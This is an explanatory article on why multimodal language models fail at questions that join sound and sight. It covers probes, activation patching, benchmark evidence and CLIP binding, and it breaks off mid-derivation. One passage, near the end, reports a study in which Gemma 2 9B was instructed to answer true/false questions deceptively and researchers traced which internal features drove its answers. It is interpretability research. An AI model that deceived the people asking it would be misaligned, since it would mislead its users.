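# Why Multimodal Models Fail to Combine Modalities: Missing Representations or Poor Use of Them

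## What it means for a model to combine modalities

A multimodal model is a neural network that accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, video or sound. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. An omnimodal model takes text, images or video, and sound together. Developers build nearly all current models of both types around a large language model, a network first trained to predict the next piece of text. They attach other networks that convert images, video or sound into a form the language model can process.

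A multimodal model can do well on each modality separately and still fail when a question needs two of them. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine omnimodal models in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*. When they asked for single facts from a video or its soundtrack, average accuracy was 94.7%. They then wrote questions that join these facts in two or three steps, using only facts that all nine models had got right. Accuracy fell to 64.1% for two steps and 62.3% for three.

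A drop like that could mean that the models lack an internal representation the joint question needs, or that they have the representation but fail to use it. It may also have a narrower cause, such as the wording of the questions, in which case it would be weak evidence about the ability in general. Distinguishing these explanations requires tracing the information through the model.

### One question, followed through a model

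Suppose a still picture shows a red violin, a blue trumpet, a green drum and a yellow guitar, none of them being played. A recording contains four seconds of trumpet, and the question asks for the colour of the instrument heard. To work out that the answer is "blue", the model needs the recording to identify the instrument and the picture to find its colour. The colours also have to be unusual, because with an ordinary brass trumpet, a model could answer "gold" from the sound alone, using what it had learned from text.

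Many published questions can be answered from one modality alone. *EvaOmni* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for audio-visual reasoning, lists examples from an older benchmark, WorldSense. One asks which instrument is on the right in a video, but the sound of a guzheng (a Chinese zither) is enough to identify it. Another asks how many instruments there are, which viewers can tell from the picture of two violinists. *OmniReasoning* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of benchmark questions can still be answered with the audio removed.

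The picture and the recording enter the model through separate encoders, which are networks that turn an input into vectors, or lists of numbers. The vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces a vector for each. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the technical report on a recent omnimodal model from Alibaba, describes the steps for sound. The system converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 128 frequency bands at each moment. The audio encoder then condenses the chart to about one vector per 160 milliseconds, so four seconds of trumpet become about 25 vectors.

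The language model cannot use these vectors yet. An adapter, a trained layer between encoder and language model, converts them into the format of the language model's own word vectors. In LLaVA, a much-studied VLM, the adapter turns 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each into 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*. Other adapters compress: the one in Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighbouring patches into one. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, describes the whole arrangement as a chain, which comes to

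answer = L(A(E(X)), C)

where X is the picture or recording, E the encoder, A the adapter, L the language model and C the text of the question. The running example has two encoders and two adapters feeding one L.

The language model now holds a single long sequence: vectors from the picture, vectors from the recording, vectors for the words of the question. It passes this sequence through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The vector that the model holds at one layer for one position in the sequence is a hidden state. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, set out how a hidden state h changes from one layer to the next, in two steps that add up to

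h(layer l) = h(layer l − 1) + a + f

Here a is the output of attention, a weighted mix of information from this position and earlier ones, and f is the output of a small network that works on this position alone. Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, and "blue" should score highest.

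The trumpet sound and the blue patches start out in different positions, and attention has to combine them somewhere. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) located part of this transfer in a large VLM by blocking attention between chosen positions. When they blocked attention from the answer to the image, the model still named many of the right objects, because the question's positions already held a summary of the image. The descriptions became useless when they stopped the question's positions from taking in that summary. Most of the transfer happened in the middle layers.

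Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, used the same blocking method on models that also take sound. One of their items resembles the running example. The model is given four pictures of instruments and one recording, and must choose the picture that matches the recording. In this format, with the recording after the pictures, information about the pictures flowed in the middle layers into the positions of the recording, and separately into the positions of the answer options. The final position then drew on both sets of positions. They ran these experiments only on questions that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how information flows when the model succeeds.

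### Composed capabilities

A composed capability requires joining information from two or more inputs or skills, each of which the model may handle separately. The colour question joins two skills, naming an instrument from a recording and naming the colour of a given instrument in a picture. If f maps the recording s to an instrument, and g maps an instrument and the picture p to a colour, the answer is g(f(s), p).

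In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied the same structure in text alone, with tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author. They measured the compositionality gap (Press et al., 2022), which is the share of cases where a model gets the whole task wrong among those where it gets each step right. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and still 39% for the largest, so part of the difficulty of combining information is unrelated to images or sound.

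Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, also require novelty, defining skill composition as combining learned skills in ways that training did not contain. This matters because a model trained on thousands of questions about the colours of sounding instruments might answer our question with one well-practised skill instead of combining several.

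They rendered text problems as images and had VLMs solve them either directly or in two calls, the first to transcribe the image and the second to reason over the transcript. Llama 3.2 11B scored 55.4% directly and 74.5% in two calls. It scored 77.0% when given the original text instead of its own transcript. This last variant is text substitution, which means giving the model the content of an image or recording as text so that perception is no longer needed. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored almost the same directly (89.5%) and in two calls (89.8%). Because the same model performs both steps, Llama's 19-point gap is very unlikely to come from a missing skill. These scores don't show where inside the model the direct route fails.

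### Four places where the example can fail

| Place of failure | State of the model in the running example |
|---|---|
| Component | No hidden state records that the sound is a trumpet, or that the pictured trumpet is blue. |
| Link | Hidden states record a trumpet sound and four coloured instruments, but nothing ties the sound to the pictured trumpet. |
| Computation | Hidden states tie the sound to the pictured trumpet, but no layer derives "blue" as the answer. |
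| Output | Some layer derives "blue", but the final scores favour another colour. |

A component can go missing in the encoder or in the adapter. Li and colleagues trained a second network to rebuild the encoder's patch vectors from the adapter's output, and the areas it rebuilt badly tended to predict where the models struggled with questions. But not every distortion is a loss. Qwen2.5-VL's adapter changed nearly 90% of the neighbour relations between images, yet a search for similar birds worked better with the adapter's output than with its input.

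A component failure is also easy to mistake for a link failure. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) describes a test in which omnimodal models match a spoken nonsense word to one of two shapes. People tend to pair "bouba" with the round shape and "kiki" with the pointed one. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same, but three open models failed. These models rated the shapes without sound almost exactly as people do, while their judgments of the spoken words alone were weak. The problem was in their hearing, so their failure on the matching test doesn't show that they can't connect sound with sight.

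In *Who Says What*, Jung, Jang and Chung (2026) report the clearest link failure. They showed omnimodal models videos in which four animals, one in each quarter of the screen, each say the name of a country, and asked which animal says, for instance, "Japan". When the models answered correctly, their hidden states first encoded when the word was spoken, then where its speaker was on the screen, then which animal that was. On the plain question, where the models often failed, the timing information still formed but the position information did not, so the models had taken in the soundtrack without connecting it to a place in the picture.

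In the colour question, once the model has found the instrument, it only has to read off the colour. Other questions require much more computation. *OmniReasoning* includes a question about the gap between a mother's birth year and a year engraved inside a ring. A model must combine a spoken age with a calendar date in the picture, work out the birth year, and compare it with the engraving. It could link all of this information correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong.

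The best-known evidence for output failures comes from questions with false premises. *Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions that get one detail of a film clip wrong, such as calling a maroon polo shirt blue. Simple classifiers using the models' hidden states could tell altered questions from unaltered ones with up to 86% accuracy for visual details, yet seven of the eight models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual premises. This contrast is less stark than it looks, because a classifier that saw only the wording of the questions reached 73.4% accuracy.

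Little is known about how often each kind of failure occurs in ordinary use. *LVOmniBench* (2026), a benchmark of long videos with sound, attributes 34% of model errors to perception, 19% to a "cross-modal semantic gap" and 23.5% to reasoning. These categories roughly match those in the table, though error labels don't measure a model's hidden states.

### Representation gaps and reasoning gaps

A representation gap is a failure that occurs because the model's hidden states lack the information the task needs. A reasoning gap is a failure to use that information correctly when the hidden states do contain it. The cases at the two ends of the table are easy to classify. The failure is a representation gap if no hidden state encodes the trumpet, and a reasoning gap if the hidden states encode "blue" but the model outputs "green".

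The link and the computation are disputed, and much of the dispute is about what to count as "the information the task needs". A failure to link a sound to a picture can be called a reasoning gap if only the raw facts count (a trumpet sounds, the trumpet in the picture is blue), because those are all present, or a representation gap if the connection between them counts as further information, because that is absent. The same dispute arises at the next step, the computation, over whether the model ought to represent the derived answer too. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of language models applied to structured data, draws a related distinction between preserving information and computing with it; a model can do the first without the second.

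Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate step in hidden states, such as the identity of a film's director when a model is given the film and must produce the director's birth year. They found it clearly in some tasks, but in others, including the film task, models answered correctly with no detectable trace of it. A model might therefore get from trumpet sound to "blue" without representing the link separately, in which case a missing link would not explain why a model fails. It seems safest to specify what each label applies to, since a model can have a representation gap for the link but not for the components.

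### How researchers look inside

To place a failure in any of these categories, researchers need to find out what the hidden states contain. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from hidden states. For the running example, a researcher would make a few thousand pairs of pictures and recordings, run the model on each pair, and save the hidden state at one chosen layer with a label such as "trumpet". The researcher then trains the classifier, leaving the model unchanged. The classifier learns a set of weights for each instrument so that the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state is highest for the correct instrument. Finally, the researcher tests the classifier on pairs not used in training. Accuracy well above chance means that the information can be read from that layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

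Billa trained probes at four points in each of five models: after the encoder, after the adapter, halfway through the language model and at its last layer. Each probe was trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the other 20%. For the four-instrument picture, a probe for the instrument heard would check the components, one for that instrument's place in the picture would check the link, and one for the colour of the answer would check the computation.

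Activation patching intervenes instead of reading. It replaces hidden states in one run with those from another run, to see whether the answer changes, and it takes three runs. In the original run the recording plays the trumpet and the model answers "blue". In the modified run the picture is the same but the recording plays the drum, and the model answers "green". For the patched run, the researcher feeds in the trumpet again, and at one chosen layer and position overwrites the hidden state with the one saved from the drum run. If the answer moves to "green", that hidden state carried the identity of the instrument and the later layers acted on it. Jung and colleagues put a number on the movement:

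effect = (score of "green" − score of "blue", patched run) − (the same difference, original run)

The method can also correct a failing run. Jung and colleagues found that the models answered correctly when the prompt listed the other three animals and their words. They copied the attention outputs, a component of the hidden state, from runs with this hint into runs without it. This had little effect at the stage where the model works out when the word was spoken, but it raised accuracy at the stage where the model connects that time to a place on the screen. This is their main evidence that the failure lies in making that connection.

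### What depends on the answer

To fix the model's answer to the colour question, a developer has to know which part to change. If the encoder does not capture the timbre of a trumpet, changing the language model cannot recover it, so the developer has to change the encoder or adapter.

If a model doesn't link sound to sight, that suggests a shortage of paired training data. Qwen Team first train the vision and audio encoders separately against a frozen language model, so at that stage each encoder learns to connect with text but not with the other encoder. In the next stage, video with its own sound makes up 0.3 trillion of roughly 2.5 trillion tokens (the units in which models process data). The obvious remedy is to add more examples that require matching sound to sight, and even a few can help. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on 400 synthetic videos with a red box around whoever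 was speaking, and its accuracy on a test about speakers rose from 44.9% to 48.8%.

If the information is present but unused, the remedy is to change the training objective. Billa studied a speech model that named the emotion in a voice correctly 17.3% of the time, about chance for six emotions. A probe on its last layer was correct 55.7% of the time. Briefly training the language model to name emotions, with the encoder and adapter unchanged, raised the model's accuracy to 61.8%. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on text alone, and its average over nine audio-visual reasoning scores rose from 39.8 to 49.4, slightly more than with training on video and sound. However, its perception got worse. Text cannot teach a model what a trumpet sounds like, so the gain presumably came from better use of what the model already took in.

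Sometimes a model can improve without further training. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026), performance improved by 7.29% when seven omnimodal models wrote out what they perceived before answering. This matters to anyone who takes a failed test as evidence that a model cannot do something. If the component is absent, the model will probably lack the ability until someone retrains a good part of the system, but if it is present, a changed prompt or a few hundred training steps may be enough for the model to answer correctly.

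## What a failed test and a successful probe can prove

"The model cannot name the colour of the instrument it hears" claims far more than "the model got 60 of these 100 questions wrong". Let a condition c fix everything that a tester can choose: the prompt, the answer format, how much the model may write before it answers, and perhaps a modest amount of extra training. Let C be the set of conditions that someone is willing to count. Then

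can do X: under at least one c in C, the model does X reliably

cannot do X: under every c in C, the model fails to do X reliably

A test samples a few members of C, often only one. A single well-run success establishes "can". The right failures can make "cannot" likely, but no finite number of them can prove it.

The claim also depends on what C includes. Any model would succeed if the prompt contained the answer, and almost any model could learn the task from scratch with enough training, so C has to exclude both. Researchers seldom state the limits they set on C. An and colleagues improved the answers of seven omnimodal models by having them first write out what they perceived, which changed c but not the weights. Whether those models could already do the task depends on whether C includes that prompt.

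### Competence, performance and task demands

Linguists have long distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A person who knows a language's grammar still garbles sentences when tired. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine's strange failure may come from a superficial limit on its performance rather than a lack of competence. One of his examples is adversarial images, pictures altered so that an image classifier gives an absurd label. The classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer that a picture looks like one thing but is really another. When experimenters asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen, they often guessed right, so the machine's error was less strange than it seemed.

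Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested this idea on language models in 2024. They borrowed a concept from developmental psychology called task demands, which are whatever a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. For example, asking a model which of two sentences is grammatical requires it to understand a question about grammar, while checking which sentence it assigns a higher probability does not. Hu and Frank compared test methods in four areas, including analogies and grammaticality, and models scored lower with the more demanding methods. The gap was largest for small models and those with little training.

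Questions that join two modalities place heavy demands of this kind on a model. They tend to be long, they add more material to the input, and they often require the model to answer with a letter from a list. These demands could explain some of the drop in performance from questions about single facts to joint questions.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapt an old analysis of human abilities to say that, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Much of their work goes into defining "tried" in a way that applies to a machine and can be measured. "Reliably" rules out luck, so one correct colour out of four doesn't prove that a model has the capability. The condition about trying matters more for failed tests. If a model treats a question about the sounding trumpet as a request to describe the picture, it fails the question, but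 on this account the failure doesn't show that it lacks the capability, because it was "trying" to do something else.

### When failure does count against an ability

Pushed far enough, this reasoning protects every claim of hidden ability from refutation, since someone can always propose one more prompt. The opposing view is that failure across varied, well-controlled tests is real evidence of absence, and the arithmetic supports it. By Bayes' rule,

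odds of absence after the tests = odds before × P(these failures | ability absent) / P(these failures | ability present)

Suppose a model with the ability would still fail a test half the time because of awkward wording or format, while a model without it would always fail. One failure then doubles the odds that the ability is absent, and five independent failures multiply those odds by 32. But if all five tests require the answer in the same awkward format, a model with the ability will tend to fail them together, so five failures are little more evidence than one.

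The number of questions matters much less than their variety. A benchmark of 10,000 items with a single prompt template tests only one member of C, though very precisely. To support the claim that a model cannot do something, tests should vary the wording, the answer format, the examples in the prompt, the amount of reasoning allowed before the answer, and the incidental features of the pictures or recordings. For the strongest version of the claim, they should also include brief fine-tuning, which can show whether a little training brings out the ability.

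The most useful addition is a matched control, a task that makes the same demands except for the ability being tested. For the colour question, the control could show the same picture, name the instrument in text and ask for its colour in the same format. A model that fails the control has trouble with something other than connecting sound and sight. If it passes the control but fails the original, that mostly rules out format and colour vocabulary as explanations.

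### "Vision language models are blind", two years on

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tests VLMs on BlindTest, a benchmark of seven visual tasks. Models count how often two bent lines cross, judge whether two discs overlap or touch, and name the letter inside a red oval. They also count interlocking circles or pentagons, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the single-coloured routes between two stations on a toy subway map. Four leading models averaged 58.07%, while guessing would give 24% and people should score 100%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%.

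The study is more careful than its title. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked every question in two wordings and varied image size and line thickness in most tasks. Worked examples, step-by-step prompts and longer thinking did not help. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75%, and its "thinking" version scored 71.59%. The researchers also ran a matched control by moving the shapes apart. With the same prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100%, so its errors came from the overlap, not from the wording of the question or the number of circles.

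Other results fit the word "blind" less well. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five interlocking circles, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases, presumably because of the Olympic logo. It seems to have answered from a learned association rather than from the picture, though it also struggled with more than six circles when they were separate. Putting a word in every cell of a grid raised GPT-4o's accuracy at counting rows and columns from 26.13% to 53.03%. On the two discs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.46% when asked whether they overlapped and 95.18% when asked whether they touched, so the wording changed the score by almost nine points even in a controlled study.

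Newer models do far better on this benchmark. Qwen reports 96.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, from February 2026. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B* page lists 97.0% for its successor and 87.2% for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Progress has been uneven, though. In Qwen's comparison, the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini scored 85.5% and 75.8%.

These scores refute the title if it is read as a claim about a type of system. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had suggested that the cause was structural, because the encoder processes the picture before the model has seen the question. Qwen3.5 is still a language model with a vision encoder attached, so it presumably processes the picture first too, and that order cannot have made the tasks impossible. The scores do not show that the 2024 models had a hidden ability, because the new models have different weights.

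A high benchmark score also supports only limited conclusions. The code behind BlindTest is public, and a developer could use it to generate any amount of training data. Qwen3.5-27B scores at most 44.6% on BabyVision, another benchmark of basic visual skills, so 97% on BlindTest does not show that a model has good visual skills in general.

### Present, readable, used

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then probed two small open VLMs. They generated 11,100 pictures of two discs and 6,300 of two lines, averaged the encoder's patch vectors for each picture, and trained linear probes on most of these averages. On held-out pictures, the probes were right at least 99.47% of the time. The probes did as well on vectors taken after the adapter. The VLMs themselves scored 33.14% and 37.78% on the lines, where guessing gives 33.33%, and 73.21% and 83.63% on the discs. The paper concludes that the language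 models have access to the information they need but fail to decode it.

"Have access to" can mean that the information is present in the vectors, that a simple probe can read it, or that the model uses it. Presence is the weakest of these, for a reason that information theory makes exact. Let X be the input, S a fact about it, and H the hidden states that the model computes from X at one layer. The mutual information I(S;H) is the number of bits by which knowing H reduces uncertainty about S. The data-processing inequality states that

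I(S;H) ≤ I(S;X)

Computing H from X can lose information about S but never add any. In the running example, four equally likely instruments give 2 bits of uncertainty, and a clean recording removes nearly all of it. The picture and the recording together also determine the answer to the composed question, "blue", so the raw files already contain all the information about that answer. If we judged a model's hidden states only by whether this information is present, they could never improve on the raw files.

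A network changes the form of information so that later steps can extract it with little computation. A linear probe tests whether this has happened, because it computes only weighted sums of the hidden state, which is also how the model's next layer starts. A more powerful probe can detect more, but its success is weaker evidence about the model. If the hidden states hold the instrument and the coloured picture separately, a large enough probe trained on them could work out "blue" by itself. Its success would then show only that the probe can combine the two.

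On this scale, the BlindTest probes establish linear readability, which is much more than presence. The encoder and adapter preserved the information about the lines crossing in a simple form. A comparison that uses no probe supports the same conclusion. LLaVA-OneVision models with the same encoder scored 18.82% with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters and 45.92% with one of 72 billion, so the encoder was not what limited the smaller model.

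The comparison between probe and model is uneven, however, because the disc probe was trained on 8,880 labelled pictures of exactly that kind, while the VLM had to answer without any such training. These probes also test representations only up to the language model's input, so they cannot show whether the information survives the first few layers. "Fails to decode it" is therefore a correct description of the outcome, but it does not identify the cause.

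### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a linear probe can learn a mapping that the model never represented. Suppose a linear probe trained on hidden states classifies the instrument in a recording as brass, woodwind, string or percussion with 96% accuracy. The hidden states may group instruments by family, or they may only distinguish individual instruments, and the probe has memorised which family each belongs to.

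Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in 2019, the control task. The researcher assigns each instrument to a family at random (trumpet to strings, violin to percussion), keeps that assignment fixed in training and testing, and trains a second probe of the same kind on the same hidden states. Nothing in the model could reflect the random families, so whatever this second probe scores above chance comes from memorising. Then

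selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

If the probe scores 90% on the random families, selectivity is 6 points, and the 96% is weak evidence that the hidden states group instruments by family. If it scores 35%, selectivity is 61 points, and the hidden states very probably group them that way. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track twelve properties of words through the training of two language models. They draw the random labels with the same frequencies as the real ones, so that uneven label frequencies cannot inflate selectivity.

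A control task needs inputs that recur, as words and instruments do. Pictures of two discs at varying distances do not recur in this way, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues checked their probe differently. When trained on discs very close to the boundary between touching and not touching, the probe also perfectly classified discs that clearly overlapped or clearly stood apart. When trained on these clear cases instead, it did badly on discs near the boundary. The first result makes it unlikely that the probe had merely memorised its training pictures. The second shows that a probe's score depends on its training examples as well as on the model.

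### Removing what the probe reads

High selectivity still leaves open whether the model uses the information. Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by taking the information away. A trained linear probe has a direction w, the set of weights it applies to the hidden state h. If w has length 1, the edited state

h′ = h − (w · h) w

gives that probe nothing to work with. The researchers repeated the step with fresh probes until none could read the property, then let the model continue from the edited states. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the change in performance estimates how much the information contributed to the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe reads a property is a poor guide to how much the model suffers without it.

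Removal can also mislead. If the trumpet's identity is also encoded at another position, or in a form that no linear probe detects, the model may perform as before, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it never used that information. If w overlaps with directions that carry other information, the edit damages those too and exaggerates the effect. Canby and colleagues argued in 2025 that an intervention must be both complete and selective for its result to be informative, and it is hard to be sure of either.

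### Readable but inert: counting in a vision transformer

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and activation patching on the same hidden states. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer, the type of network that serves as the vision encoder in most VLMs, to count from one to ten black shapes on a white grid. After training, it made no mistakes on the training or test pictures. The network keeps one vector for each image patch and an extra vector, the CLS token, which gathers information from the whole picture and is used to produce the final count.

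Researchers ran the model on a picture of a small square and a longer rectangle, where it answered 2, and on a copy without the rectangle, where it answered 1. They then copied hidden states between the two runs, one layer at a time.

Copying the rectangle's hidden state into the run without it changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. This is expected, since the copy effectively inserts the missing shape. More surprisingly, in the middle layers, copying the hidden state of the square, which is in both pictures, from the two-shape run into the one-shape run also changed the answer from 1 to 2. The reverse copy changed 2 to 1. The square's hidden state must therefore have contained information about the rest of the picture by the middle layers, and later layers used it. Copying the CLS token had an effect only in the last layers.

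Next they trained linear probes to read the total count from each kind of hidden state.

| Hidden state | Probe's accuracy for the count | Effect of copying it |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, middle layers | weak, rising with depth | changes the answer |
| Shapes, final layers | above 90% | none |
| CLS token, middle layers | above 90% | none |
| CLS token, final layers | high | changes the answer |

In the middle two rows, a probe can easily read the count, but copying it has no effect. In the first row, a probe reads the count poorly, even though the model depends on it. A researcher using only probes would have been wrong about where the model uses the count.

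The patterns held across 20 pairs of pictures, and the pictures with more shapes help to explain the first row. Copying the rectangle's middle-layer state from a picture with three shapes into a run with the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3. These states seem to carry a rough signal, something like "there are more shapes", which fits the weak probe results.

The inert cases have simpler explanations than the word "dissociation" suggests. At the end of the network, the answer depends only on the CLS token, so information at other positions cannot affect it after the last attention step. Similarly, in language models, information at the image positions after the last layer cannot affect the answer. For the CLS token in the middle layers, Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding new signals from the patches, which would overwrite whatever the experimenter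 had copied in. If so, the information contributes to an estimate that the model is still updating, and "unused" would be too strong.

The evidence on weak readability is less secure. The dataset had 1,000 pictures, 750 of them for training, and each probe had to sort vectors of 768 numbers into ten classes. With more data, the probes might have done better on the middle layers. The experiment also used only one small network trained on one artificial task, so it shows that how readable information is can differ from how much the network uses it, but not how often this happens.

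### The same question inside a probe's weights

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemma 2 9B, a text-only language model, used the same parts of its hidden state as a probe for truth. The model labelled factual statements "True" or "False" after being told to answer deceptively. The probe, which already existed, separated true from false statements almost perfectly using the hidden state at layer 20.

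To define "parts", they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, here 16,384:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Each direction d is a feature, and f is how strongly that feature is active. The researchers ranked all the features twice. The first ranking used alignment with the probe, the size of w · d, which measures how much the probe would respond to the feature. The second used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in f would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance alone would give two or three.

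Then they deleted groups of features by subtracting their f·d terms and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that were at the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's reading, however, shifted about five times as much when the probe-only features were removed as when the shared ones were. The model kept giving valid answers, so the flips did not come from general damage.

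These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole probe direction, 18.1% of answers flipped, so the model did use what the probe read. But the probe's weights don't reliably show which features matter. A third ranking, which also counted how active each feature was, did much better, flipping 17.6% of answers with 16 features. In a stricter check that ranked features on one half of the statements and deleted them on the other, the contrast also shrank, with 12.2% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

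Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", regardless of which answer was correct, and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features influence the answer, but deleting them did not make the model honest. Developers who try to repair a model by editing the features a probe identifies can expect similar side effects.

Models differ in how much they rely on information that a probe can read. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the hidden states that encode membership in a larger group, such as dolphins among the cetaceans. In Qwen3 14B they could read an organism's group correctly 80% of the time, but pushing the hidden states towards another group changed the answer as intended in only 12% of cases. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B the figures were 90% and 65%. They used only examples that the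 models answered correctly, so Qwen3 14B had the knowledge but must have used it mostly through something other than these directions.

Vectors in a VLM can resemble the relevant part of a picture and still contribute little to the answer. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained a VLM to produce extra vectors after taking in a picture and before answering. The training pushed these vectors to resemble the relevant part of the picture, which should make them act as a visual working memory. A probe for the correct answer scored 32.5% on the last vector, against 69.1% on the hidden state that produces the answer. Setting all the vectors to zero lowered the score on a visual search test by only 2.6 points. Across five versions of the training, those whose vectors most closely resembled their targets had the lowest accuracy.

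### Why a failed linear probe does not prove absence

A probe can also fail where the information is present. The best-known case comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white stones. Researchers trained a small language model on records of moves, then looked for the board position in its hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

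The information is almost the same in both versions, since whether a stone is black follows from whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. But no weighted sum of those two facts can compute the color, because a stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. The researchers first tested for black and white, categories that the model did not use.

Some information has a shape that no single direction captures. Lee and colleagues list models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and others that arrange numbers along a spiral. A probe for a single line from Monday to Sunday would miss the circle. A researcher may also probe the wrong position. In the colour question, the link between the sound and the pictured trumpet could be stored at the positions of the trumpet's patches or of the recording. A probe on the last word of the question would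 then find nothing. Averaging the vectors over all patches, as the BlindTest probes did, could erase a link that depends on position.

The mathematics is just as one-sided. Zhang and colleagues cite a bound that turns a probe's performance into a statement about information:

I(S;H) ≥ (uncertainty about S) − (the probe's average error)

The error here is the probe's cross-entropy on held-out examples, which is large when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. If four instruments are equally likely and the average error is 0.3 bits, the hidden states hold at least 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 bits of information about the instrument. A probe with an error of 2 bits gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for any hidden states. A failed probe therefore can't show that the information is absent, because that would require an upper bound.

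As with failed tests, the right set of failed probes can be persuasive. The researcher should try every layer and the plausible positions, use some non-linear probes, define the labels in more than one way, and confirm that the same method can read other facts of similar difficulty from the same hidden states. The evidence is much stronger if the fact was readable earlier in the network but stops being readable at a particular point. It is stronger still if pairs of inputs that differ in the relevant fact produce nearly identical hidden states throughout a layer. For example, if the audio adapter produced almost the same vectors for a trumpet and a cornet, the language model would have very little information to tell them apart.

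### Reading the two results together

Running both a test and a probe can give four combinations of results. The table assumes that the probe looks for the fact the test requires, at a stated layer, and has passed a control for memorising.

| Test | Probe | What the pair licenses | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Succeeds | The model can do the task under the conditions tested, and the fact is readable at that layer. | Whether the answer depended on that hidden state. Patching or removal can tell. |
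| Passed | Fails | The model got the answer without the fact being linearly readable at that place. | Whether it holds the fact in another form or place, or answered by a shortcut that does not need it. |
| Failed | Succeeds | The fact had not been lost by that layer, so its loss before then does not explain the failure. | Whether later layers lose it, fail to use it, or lack something else, such as the link between sound and picture. A different prompt might also succeed. |
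| Failed | Fails | A representation gap is possible, and becomes likely if varied tests and varied probes all fail while their controls succeed. | Whether the test demanded too much, or the probe looked for the wrong category, in the wrong place or in the wrong form. |

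## Matching colours to objects in image–text matching models

The simplest models that relate two modalities do not generate text at all. They take a picture and a caption and return one number for how well the two match. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images. An image encoder turns the whole picture into a single vector i, a text encoder turns the whole caption into a single vector t, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

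score = (i · t) / (|i| |t|)

No layer of CLIP processes the image and the text together, so a failure to combine them can only come from the image vector, the text vector or the comparison between the two vectors.

### What the score has to capture

Suppose one picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, and another shows a blue cube and a red ball. The captions are "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball". If the text encoder simply added up a vector for each word, both captions would get the same total:

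red + cube + blue + ball = blue + cube + red + ball

Both captions would then get the same score with any picture. Researchers call such a representation a bag of words, because it records which words occur but not how they belong together. Attaching each feature to the right object is called binding.

Let i₁ and t₁ be the vectors for the first picture and its caption, and i₂ and t₂ those for the second, all scaled to length 1. To pick the right caption for both pictures, CLIP needs i₁ · t₁ > i₁ · t₂ and i₂ · t₂ > i₂ · t₁. Adding the two conditions gives

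(i₁ − i₂) · (t₁ − t₂) > 0

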